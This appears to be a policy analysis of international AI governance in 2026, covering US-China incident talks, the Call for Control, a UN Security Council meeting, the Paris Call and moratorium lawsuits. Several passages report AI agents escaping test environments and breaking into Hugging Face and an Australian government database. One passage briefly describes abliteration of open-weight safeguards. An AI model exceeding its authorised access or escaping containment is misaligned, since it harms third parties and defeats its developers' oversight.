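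EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also did not define which incidents would trigger one. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Bessent's September proposal was limited to national security and might not have covered that breach, but the "serious incidents" in his November speech probably would have included it.

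The second step is weak in the United States, and the US government can't warn China about a failure that a company has kept to itself. The American reporting duties that GCSP's article describes come from state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while Trump's executive order on frontier models is voluntary.

Open-weight models create another difficulty. If a criminal in a third country downloads Kimi K3, removes its safeguards and attacks a bank, the Chinese developer may never find out, and it is unclear whether the attack would count as an incident involving a Chinese model. An agreement on incidents more clearly leaves out deliberate operations, because no intelligence agency will report its own hacking.

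The channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could prevent some incidents, but sharing test methods is a much smaller step than sharing results or agreeing to hold back a model that fails.

### The dangers both governments name

The article that GCSP republished first appeared on the Forbes website and presents a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It argues that the major powers are converging on four extreme risks:

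- AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of people on a very large scale
- autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control

It also finds growing agreement that developers should test the most capable models for these dangers before release. One way to identify those models is by the amount of computation used to train them. South Korean rules and a framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, both use a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations, and a draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable one. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes an international band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with evidence of what a model can do. The top of the band is ten times the bottom, so where negotiators set the threshold could determine whether a rule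 covers a particular model. The group also accepts that the figures would need regular review, since better methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less computation.

The overlap is real, but much of the evidence comes from outside the two national governments. For the US, the article relies on state laws, the draft bill and Trump's order, which is mainly about hacking. For China, it cites the TC260 standards and a framework that the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, two months after the article. The 2025 version, which was guidance, not law, had already listed loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks.

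Chinese and American evaluators could therefore compare tests for hacking or weapons knowledge without first arguing about whether those dangers matter, though it is unclear whether their governments would act on the results.

The two governments also stress different dangers. Xi spoke of human control in both Washington and Shenzhen. Bessent has said that humans should keep their judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, but American policy has concentrated on hackers, terrorists and the theft of American models. Each emphasis suits its government, because strict rules on loss of control would mostly burden the American companies that build the most capable systems, while rules against misuse by outsiders would be hardest on the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

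### Why each sees the other as the obstacle

Many Americans see competition with China as the reason not to slow down. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who announced a precautionary slowdown that month, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". On this view, an American limit that China did not match would give the lead to a government that Washington trusts less. American officials also suspect Chinese laboratories of distilling American models.

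For Beijing, the obstacle is American control over the technology. Roytburg listed looser limits on chips among Xi's main requests for the Washington summit. Instead, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Chinese officials can reasonably ask why a government that wants to cooperate on shared dangers also restricts its partner's access to chips. They could see a limit on frontier training as a way to preserve the American lead.

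### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

GCSP's article argues that the case for cooperation rests on the few outcomes that would be catastrophic for every power at once. It notes that aviation safety, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical measures. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is less hopeful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

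Considering the risks of each measure separately makes their views easier to reconcile. A government that warns its rival may suffer some embarrassment and perhaps give up a little secrecy, but it loses very little if the rival never sends a warning back. A limit on training is much riskier to accept. If both countries agreed to delay a dangerous model for six months and one secretly carried on, it would gain six months, and the other might not find out until its rival released the model. A government that sincerely feared catastrophe could still refuse such a deal because it could not check compliance.

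The two governments may also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, even if they agree on a list of dangers. If one thinks loss of control is a serious possibility within a few years and the other considers it remote, they will accept very different sacrifices to prevent it.

The Cold War is a precedent for starting small, but it also shows how long the next step can take. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Limits on AI training would be harder to check this way, because satellite images can show where a data centre is but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or doing ordinary commercial work.

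A shared interest in survival was probably enough for the United States and China to agree on the incident channel. They have not agreed on rules, and there is little reason to expect them to without some form of verification. The channel could still help if officials used it regularly and learned which of the other side's reports to believe.

### What other governments gain and lose

Other countries would benefit if the two governments avoided a crisis over a misunderstood cyber incident, and might also get earlier warnings. If an American model found a flaw in widely used software and the United States told China, both would have reason to get it fixed, and the repair would protect users elsewhere.

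But the two governments could also make decisions that affect everyone's access to AI. A protocol to keep advanced models from rogue actors might lead them to restrict the open weights that many other governments want. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open source. The same objection would apply to a joint US–Chinese restriction on open weights, and countries outside the talks would have had no chance to argue for exceptions.

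American allies, by contrast, worry that the United States might relax its own controls in return for Chinese cooperation on AI or trade. The members of Pax Silica are trying to rely less on China for minerals and chips, often at some expense, and they could end up having paid for a policy that the United States changed without them.

The September agreement also does not provide for telling anyone outside the two governments about an incident. If Washington and Beijing both knew that a model was breaking into a common type of banking software, a bank in Nairobi that used the software would depend on one of them, or on the developer, to pass on the warning.

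## The calls for international control of frontier AI, September to November 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and to an Australian government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems during tests, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

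The incident channel that the United States and China planned would serve only those two governments. Other governments wanted more than that and issued two joint texts, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Between those dates, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

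### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his reasons a few days before the first text came out. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). A researcher at Anthropic had publicly warned about the speed of AI development the week before, and Støre was already discussing the subject with foreign colleagues.

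Støre's name heads the list of signatories, followed by those of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and prime minister, Petteri Orpo. The text, in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long and makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
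2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

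In their first request, the leaders asked companies for mandatory tests, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass a law. They also did not say who would count as a qualified evaluator or what would happen to a model that failed.

Tests before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach either, because the agents escaped during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. A rule that applies only when a company is about to release a model comes too late to prevent that kind of accident.

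Incident reporting fits the events of 2026 better. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the call, and two days later he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into the government database in June. Australia learned of the breach only months after it happened, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Governments can share only what they know, so the second request also depends on companies reporting promptly.

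The third request goes further than any of the summit declarations. The leaders put verification and capability thresholds into a text for heads of government, which the hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits had not done. But a request to "explore" the institution does not commit anyone to build it. Even if built, it would only convene states when a model crossed a threshold, with no stated power to stop the model's developer.

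The leaders promised that stronger oversight would not make the benefits of AI more unequal between countries. The only access they described in detail was to science, expertise and evaluation. Under the call, a Kenyan regulator might get help testing a model that Kenyan banks wanted to use, but it would get no assurance that the supplier's government would let the banks keep using the model, and no help buying computing power. The promise is narrow, but it responds to a common complaint from developing countries that they have to accept other people's judgments about which models are safe.

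Professor Morten Goodwin told Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, that the appeal had no real power, and other Norwegian experts called it toothless (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). They are right about the text, which has no deadline and imposes no duty on its signatories. The criticism matters less if the aim was to find out how many governments would publicly back mandatory testing and an international institution, which nobody knew until September.

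### Whether the signatories were a Western club

Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries had signed by 21 September, along with the president of the European Commission.

| Region | Signatories on 21 September |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, European Commission |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
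| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

The list stayed open for others to join. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. Another government may have signed overnight, or the count may have included Finland twice because both its president and its prime minister are on the list.

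Critics could easily dismiss the group as a Western club, because two Nordic governments led it and thirteen of its twenty countries are Canada, Australia and European states. No country from Latin America or South Asia had signed.

But the other seven are hard to dismiss. South Africa had stayed off the New Delhi list, so it does not endorse every AI text. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's WAICO. Kenya and the United Arab Emirates want AI investment and had commercial reasons to avoid annoying American companies.

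The West was also divided. The United States, Britain, France and Japan had not signed, and neither had most EU members, although the European Commission had. China and India had not signed either.

None of the signatories is home to one of the leading AI developers. They buy frontier models, or suffer the consequences when one goes wrong, but have little influence over how companies build them, so "importers' club" would describe the group better than "Western club". Its members found it fairly easy to ask for mandatory tests because most of the cost would fall on companies in other countries.

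### The Security Council meeting

Delegations raised AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly that week, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France used its rotating presidency of the Security Council to convene a ministerial meeting on 23 September.

France first had to show that the subject belonged in the Council, whose job is international peace and security. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to more people. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued more broadly that any technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He also warned against regulating AI too much or too little.

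The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which the General Assembly cannot. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them, and those five took quite different positions.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, made the most extensive proposals. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he compared AI to nuclear technology, which governments had regulated to "make the most of its potential and avoid the worst".

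Britain was nearly as ambitious but preferred another forum. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the heads of AI companies "are right" to warn that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. He wanted a single set of global standards and said Britain would make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Although the G20 has no veto, it cannot bind its members.

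Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, repeated the refusal he had given in New Delhi. He said worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits. Some diplomats in the room may have doubted him, because his government had cut off their access to two of its best models three months earlier. President Trump had said the day before Kratsios spoke that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

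China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported international cooperation and said technology companies should accept public regulation, but he spent much of his speech on access. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", promoted open-source models, and warned against "digital hegemony" and a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forces other countries to take sides. His two main requests, public regulation and open-source models, are hard to reconcile because a regulator has little control over an open-source model once people have downloaded it.

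Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant first of all keeping humans in control of AI. The deputy ambassador also said that each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that any international dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. In a body that worked this way, Russia could block any decision, and companies and civil society groups would have no formal role.

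Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued after the meeting that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. That is fair for rules in general, since even Russia and China wanted governments to control the technology. But the United States was less isolated on international rules, because Russia also wanted national governments to keep making the decisions.

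Nearly everyone at the UN that week supported "human control", but they meant different things by it. President Zelenskyy of Ukraine was worried about machines that choose targets on a battlefield, while Bengio and Altman were worried about systems that escape their own developers. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a company's test environment, nor would better containment at AI companies limit the weapons used in Ukraine. Signatories could therefore endorse "human control" in a joint declaration without agreeing on which problem they intended to solve.

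### What the scientist and the companies asked for

Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) is the source for most of their requests below.

| Speaker | On incidents | On testing and standards | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Licences for frontier AI |
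| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, accurate reporting and classification, and secure channels for warnings | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks | No company should build a system without strong evidence that it can be kept safe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify commitments | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
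| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an agent did | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosure | Wider use of open-source AI |

All four wanted incident reporting, which is also in the September call and in the plan that Trump and Xi agreed two days later. No other measure had such broad support that autumn. Delangue's version would be the most useful to investigators, because a full record shows each step an agent took. It would also be the hardest for companies to accept, because it could expose security weaknesses or customers' data.

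Amodei started with the biological weapons ban because it was narrow enough for every country to support. A convention has forbidden states to develop such weapons since 1975, so a ban on using AI to develop them would add little to states' own duties. It could add something if it required governments to make companies block requests for help with such weapons, and if someone checked compliance.

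Businesses seldom ask for more rules, so the companies' support for them needs explaining. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had validated the reports of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain commercially from common standards, because less careful rivals would have to meet them too. Delangue had a similar interest in openness, because his company hosts open models. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but governments should seek advice from people without a commercial interest.

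Bengio disagreed with the companies about the race between them, which he called "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". He said of their claim that they would slow down if they could: "They can." Any one company could stop training, but that doesn't answer Anthropic's argument that it cannot safely pause while its rivals carry on. Licences would address that problem, at least within one country, because they would apply to every developer there.

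Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Delangue also told the Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had hindered its defence. This was a much more concrete argument for openness than anything Fu said, especially for a government choosing between a restricted American model and an open Chinese one.

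### Who signed the Paris Call

President Macron hosted the next meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, including Altman, Amodei and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Many joined by video.

The first reports named six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, listed these countries and ten companies. The official list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, for a total of nine governments. It names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The earlier list also included Sakana AI of Japan, but it is unclear whether that company signed.

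The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Five of the nine governments that did had also signed the September call. The four new signatories included Britain, France and Japan, whose absence in September had stood out.

### The Paris Call clause by clause

The signatories made three sets of commitments, on evaluation, accountability and information sharing. Some apply to everyone, and others apply only to governments (which the text calls "policy makers") or only to developers.

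| Subject | Who | What they promised | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models | All | "committed to establishing" it | No date |
| Test results | All | "agree to publish" findings in a standard format, and create a shared repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | All | "strict compliance", with independent evaluation | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
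| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" to clarify who is responsible | No promise to legislate |
| Disclosure | Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
| Outside testing | Developers | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices" |
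| Shutdown | Developers | Build fail-safe mechanisms, including for training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" and the importance of addressing it | While keeping the benefits of open weights |
| Internal governance | Developers | "committed to working on" a clear structure with independent oversight | No standard for it |
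| Incident reports | All | "recognize the value" of sharing timely information | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" secure, confidential channels | Concerns need "reasonable grounds" |

The clause on outside testing is the weakest relative to its importance. It uses "appropriate" twice and lets the developer decide what that means. A company that had never let outsiders test a model during training could refuse to start, by saying this would be inconsistent with existing practices, without breaking its promise.

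The clause on safety standards is much more strongly worded, requiring "strict compliance", but its effect depends on which standards exist. The US federal government has no compulsory safety standard for frontier models, and President Trump has barred agencies from using his executive order to require licences. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the clause therefore mostly restates their duty to obey the law where such standards are compulsory. It could have more effect in a country without its own testing agency. Sierra Leone, for example, could recognise a British or Japanese standard, and the companies have promised to comply with standards that a national authority recognises.

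The shutdown clause responds to the summer's incidents. It covers training and internal use, and so includes the period in which the Hugging Face breach began, which the September call's tests before deployment would have missed. The clause is limited to operations within a developer's control, which is reasonable because nobody can promise to switch off someone else's computer. But it would not cover an agent that had copied itself onto outside machines, or any downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

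On open weights, the developers mention "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. They agree that open-weight models have benefits and that abliteration is risky, but do not say what anyone should do about it. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses rely partly on open models, signed the same sentence as Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, and the three probably could not have agreed on a firmer one.

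Suppose an OpenAI agent broke into a Dutch hospital's computer systems. OpenAI and the Dutch government have both signed the Paris Call, so OpenAI would be expected to have a way of shutting the agent down. It would not be expected to warn the hospital by any deadline, because the signatories only recognised the value of "timely" information. An employee who thought OpenAI was hiding the breach would be better placed than the hospital, at least in the Netherlands, because the Dutch government has promised to provide a confidential channel, and anyone can check in a year's time whether it exists.

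### How the two calls differ

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | Under national standards, or where appropriate |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Value of sharing recognised; mechanism to be explored |
| International institution | To be explored | Not mentioned |
| Access | No wider gap; expertise and evaluation for all regions | AI "widely available to all"; test methods and results easier for all regions to use |
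| Shutdown and whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Promised |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | 9 governments and at least 9 companies |

The Paris Call praised the September call in its preamble, but dropped its most ambitious idea, the international institution, and changed "mandatory" to "where appropriate". Two of the leading developers signed the Paris Call, whereas the leaders in September were mostly making demands of companies that had not agreed to them. The qualifiers were probably among the concessions made to get the developers' signatures, though neither side has published its drafts.

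The two texts treat access similarly. In both, governments offer to help poorer countries evaluate models, which is useful to regulators. Neither text commits its signatories to supplying a model, paying for computing power, or keeping a service running during a security scare. The Paris text gives some importance to open-weight development, which the September call leaves out.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. The signatories set no common limits on risk, which is an important gap. At Seoul in 2024, companies had at least promised to define thresholds that they would not cross, though each could choose its own. The Paris signatories cite those commitments approvingly but do not change the thresholds.

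Macron described the result differently. He wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and making developers responsible. The table of clauses supports CeSIA's account more than his. Developers accepted some responsibility, but on alerts the signatories committed to a general aim and have yet to decide whether they need a mechanism. A French official could fairly reply that no companies would have signed a text with penalties. That would not excuse the lack of a date for the common evaluation framework, since setting one would have placed very little burden on the companies and let everyone else check whether it was met.

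Britain continued to prepare its own effort. A foreign office minister told Parliament on 27 November that the government would publish its G20 priorities after the Miami summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that three days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. This principle should be easy to agree on, since Russia had supported human control at the Security Council, but the single set of standards that Miliband wanted will be much harder.

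### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 23 November, António Guterres proposed a deadline, which both earlier calls lacked. He asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

He gave the Security Council more detail the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He wanted governments to hold AI companies accountable as they do makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. He also repeated his call for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, a subject of separate negotiations.

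Guterres's comparison with aircraft and medicines is useful because regulators in both industries can keep a product off the market until its maker shows it is safe. Few governments can do that with a frontier model today. An international framework could not solve this problem by itself, since aviation safety also depends on national authorities that certify aircraft and can ground them.

A year is very short for this kind of work. After governments accepted the idea of the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, they took about eleven months just to settle the terms, and neither body can issue orders. The second Dialogue, in May 2027, could help by reaching the "common understandings" that its co-chairs have to seek. But Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to decide how hard to push for his deadline.

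Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz in September that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but had not been "kicked out of the car yet". Guterres can set a date and keep the subject on the agenda, but he cannot make the United States attend. Kratsios told the Council the same month that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

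### The calls for a moratorium

Some civil society groups think tests and reports are not enough and want companies to stop building more capable systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. On 12 November 2026, three days after the Paris meeting, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders.

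Neither of the governments' two texts calls for a general halt. The Paris Call's shutdown clause comes closest, listing pauses among the measures a developer should be able to take with its own model.

The case for a moratorium is strongest if nobody knows how to control the next generation of systems. Testing could then reveal a danger that nobody knows how to fix, and the test itself may be dangerous, as the escape of OpenAI's agents suggests. The case is weaker if companies can make steady progress on control while they build, because they would need capable models to study for that work.

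The effect on access would depend on the rule governments adopted. If they halted all training beyond a certain level, existing models would stay in use, and countries that are behind could catch up using open weights. If they let a few approved companies continue, the rule would protect those companies' lead, which is what Pakistan and China say they fear from safety measures.

A moratorium would also have to apply almost everywhere. A California court could order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, but it would have no practical way to stop Moonshot in Beijing.

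## Who signed what, and where the next meetings are likely to divide

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued five major AI declarations and founded two organisations that other countries could join. Few governments signed or joined all of them, and their choices do not divide neatly into an American and a Chinese camp.

| Government | Bletchley 2023 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Pax Silica | WAICO | Call for Control | Paris Call |
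|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the EU | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
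| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The New Delhi column uses the list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026)*, and the lists for the other four declarations also come from a government that hosted or signed them. The Pax Silica column shows membership after the June 2026 summit. The WAICO column comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. That article lists 37 members, one fewer than China's foreign ministry counted in November. The Call for Control column covers signatures up to 21 September, though the call stayed open after that.

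### Blocs that overlap

The New Delhi declaration is the only text in the table that all ten governments endorsed. The only other one that both the United States and China endorsed is the Bletchley declaration.

Pax Silica and WAICO look most like rival blocs. Five of the ten governments joined only Pax Silica, three joined only WAICO, and Kazakhstan joined both. France has joined neither in its own name. The European Commission signed Pax Silica for the EU, but Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed it, so they evidently thought a national signature added something.

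The two groups have different purposes, though, and each has members that would be useful to the other. Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO, ranks fourth in the world for net exports of AI-related hardware, according to International Monetary Fund figures in The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*. That would make it a useful member of a partnership built to secure the supply of chips.

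Some members of both WAICO and Pax Silica signed the Call for Control, but the countries that lead those groups, China and the United States, did not. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed it in September, after helping to found WAICO in July. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to Pax Silica, also signed. These smaller members were willing to go further on frontier safety than their groups' leaders.

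Kazakhstan has the most varied record. In June it joined the American-led AI Opportunity Partnership. Its government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* describes the partnership as focusing on "pro-innovation regulation", and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the same text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Three months later, Kazakhstan's president asked for mandatory tests of frontier models. The two positions are compatible, since tests of a few foreign developers would cost Kazakh start-ups nothing, but they show that a government's signature on one text is weak evidence of what it will sign next.

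### Stronger texts and shorter lists

Weaker texts have generally attracted more signatures. The New Delhi declaration, which calls for no action, has 89 signatory countries. Nine governments have signed the Paris Call, which contains a few promises that outsiders could check, such as confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Two of the seven do not fit this pattern. WAICO rests on a treaty, the strongest legal form, yet it has more members than Bletchley had signatories. The Call for Control is more demanding than the Paris Call on testing and institutions, and more than twice as many countries signed it. But WAICO seems to impose few duties on its members, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control were mostly asking companies and the UN to act. How much a text requires of its own signatories therefore explains the numbers better than its legal form or the strength of its language.

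Seven cases are too few to prove this, and the length of a list also depends on whom the host invited. The UK government lists 28 countries as represented at Bletchley and treats all of them as parties to the declaration. New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The Paris statement refers to participants from over 100 countries, but the list the Élysée released on 11 February 2025 names only 57. (It has 73 entries because it also includes international organisations, research institutes and a company, and names Estonia twice.) A larger share of the attending countries endorsed the text at Bletchley than at Paris or New Delhi, even though the Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophe. Britain had chosen a small group of guests, which made agreement easier.

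### What signatures cannot show

A list of signatories does not show why other governments did not sign. After the Paris summit, Reuters reported that the United States had given no immediate reason for not signing. A British spokesperson said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", a reason general enough to apply to any refusal.

A country may also not sign for reasons unrelated to the text. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Call for Control in September, but in November they signed the Paris Call, which praises it. France was preparing its own meetings that autumn and may have preferred to wait for them.

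Most signatories on the list published by the President of Finland are presidents and prime ministers, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The leaders of eight of the EU's 27 members also signed, but her signature does not commit the other 19.

Signing is only the first step for WAICO's members. When Cao and Sun reported China's ratification in November, the other founding members still had to complete their own procedures.

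Most importantly, the table doesn't show whether signatories kept their promises. A government could have "Yes" in every column without ever having tested a model.

### How domestic law limits what governments can sign

Governments also avoid promises that their own laws would prevent them from keeping. The EU is the clearest case. In the summer of 2026 it finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. Tanner and colleagues explain that this postponed the AI Act's obligations for developers of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. High-risk systems include AI used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

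European ministers will therefore attend the 2027 summit in Geneva six months before these rules apply. They could hardly sign a promise to enforce compulsory checks on such systems immediately, because companies would not yet be legally required to carry them out. They would also find it awkward to press Kenya or Brazil to move faster than Europe. The delay does not affect the Act's separate duties for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, so the EU can still support strong language on frontier testing. Its position is weakest on present harms, where European governments have often been the most demanding.

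EU procedure also constrains signing, even for texts that create no legal duty. Before the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union opened a written vote on 5 February 2025, extended it twice, and closed it the next evening with every delegation in favour. If another host rewrote a declaration on the last night of talks, the Commission might have to consult 27 governments again before signing.

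The American president can endorse a voluntary declaration on his own authority. A treaty would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a general licensing system for AI models would probably need an act of Congress. Trump has also ruled out licences under his order on frontier models. He could change the order, but until he does, his negotiators can cite it as a reason to refuse anything compulsory.

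### The meetings of 2027

Three meetings are likely to matter most.

| Meeting | Date and host | Agenda | How it reaches decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, second session | May 2027, New York, United Nations | Seven themes, and "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance | Co-chairs consult governments and seek agreement; the result binds nobody |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027, Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | The host drafts a text, and each government decides whether to endorse it |
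| G20 | During Britain's 2027 presidency | Britain wants to include AI standards | Members seek consensus on a non-binding declaration |

The New York session is the last that the General Assembly has authorised, so the Dialogue will need a new mandate to continue after it. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised contrasted this with the three-year term of the UN's scientific panel. The co-chairs are therefore under pressure to produce something. If they fail, opponents will have a good argument for letting the Dialogue lapse, but critics will also question whether it should continue if the outcome is worded very generally. The panel's next annual report will inform the session, and the panel also plans briefs on child safety and the environment before then.

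Switzerland is a convenient host for the summit in June. It endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, and it is not on SESEC's list of WAICO members or the published lists for the two autumn calls. The summit's theme does not specify which kind of trust will be discussed.

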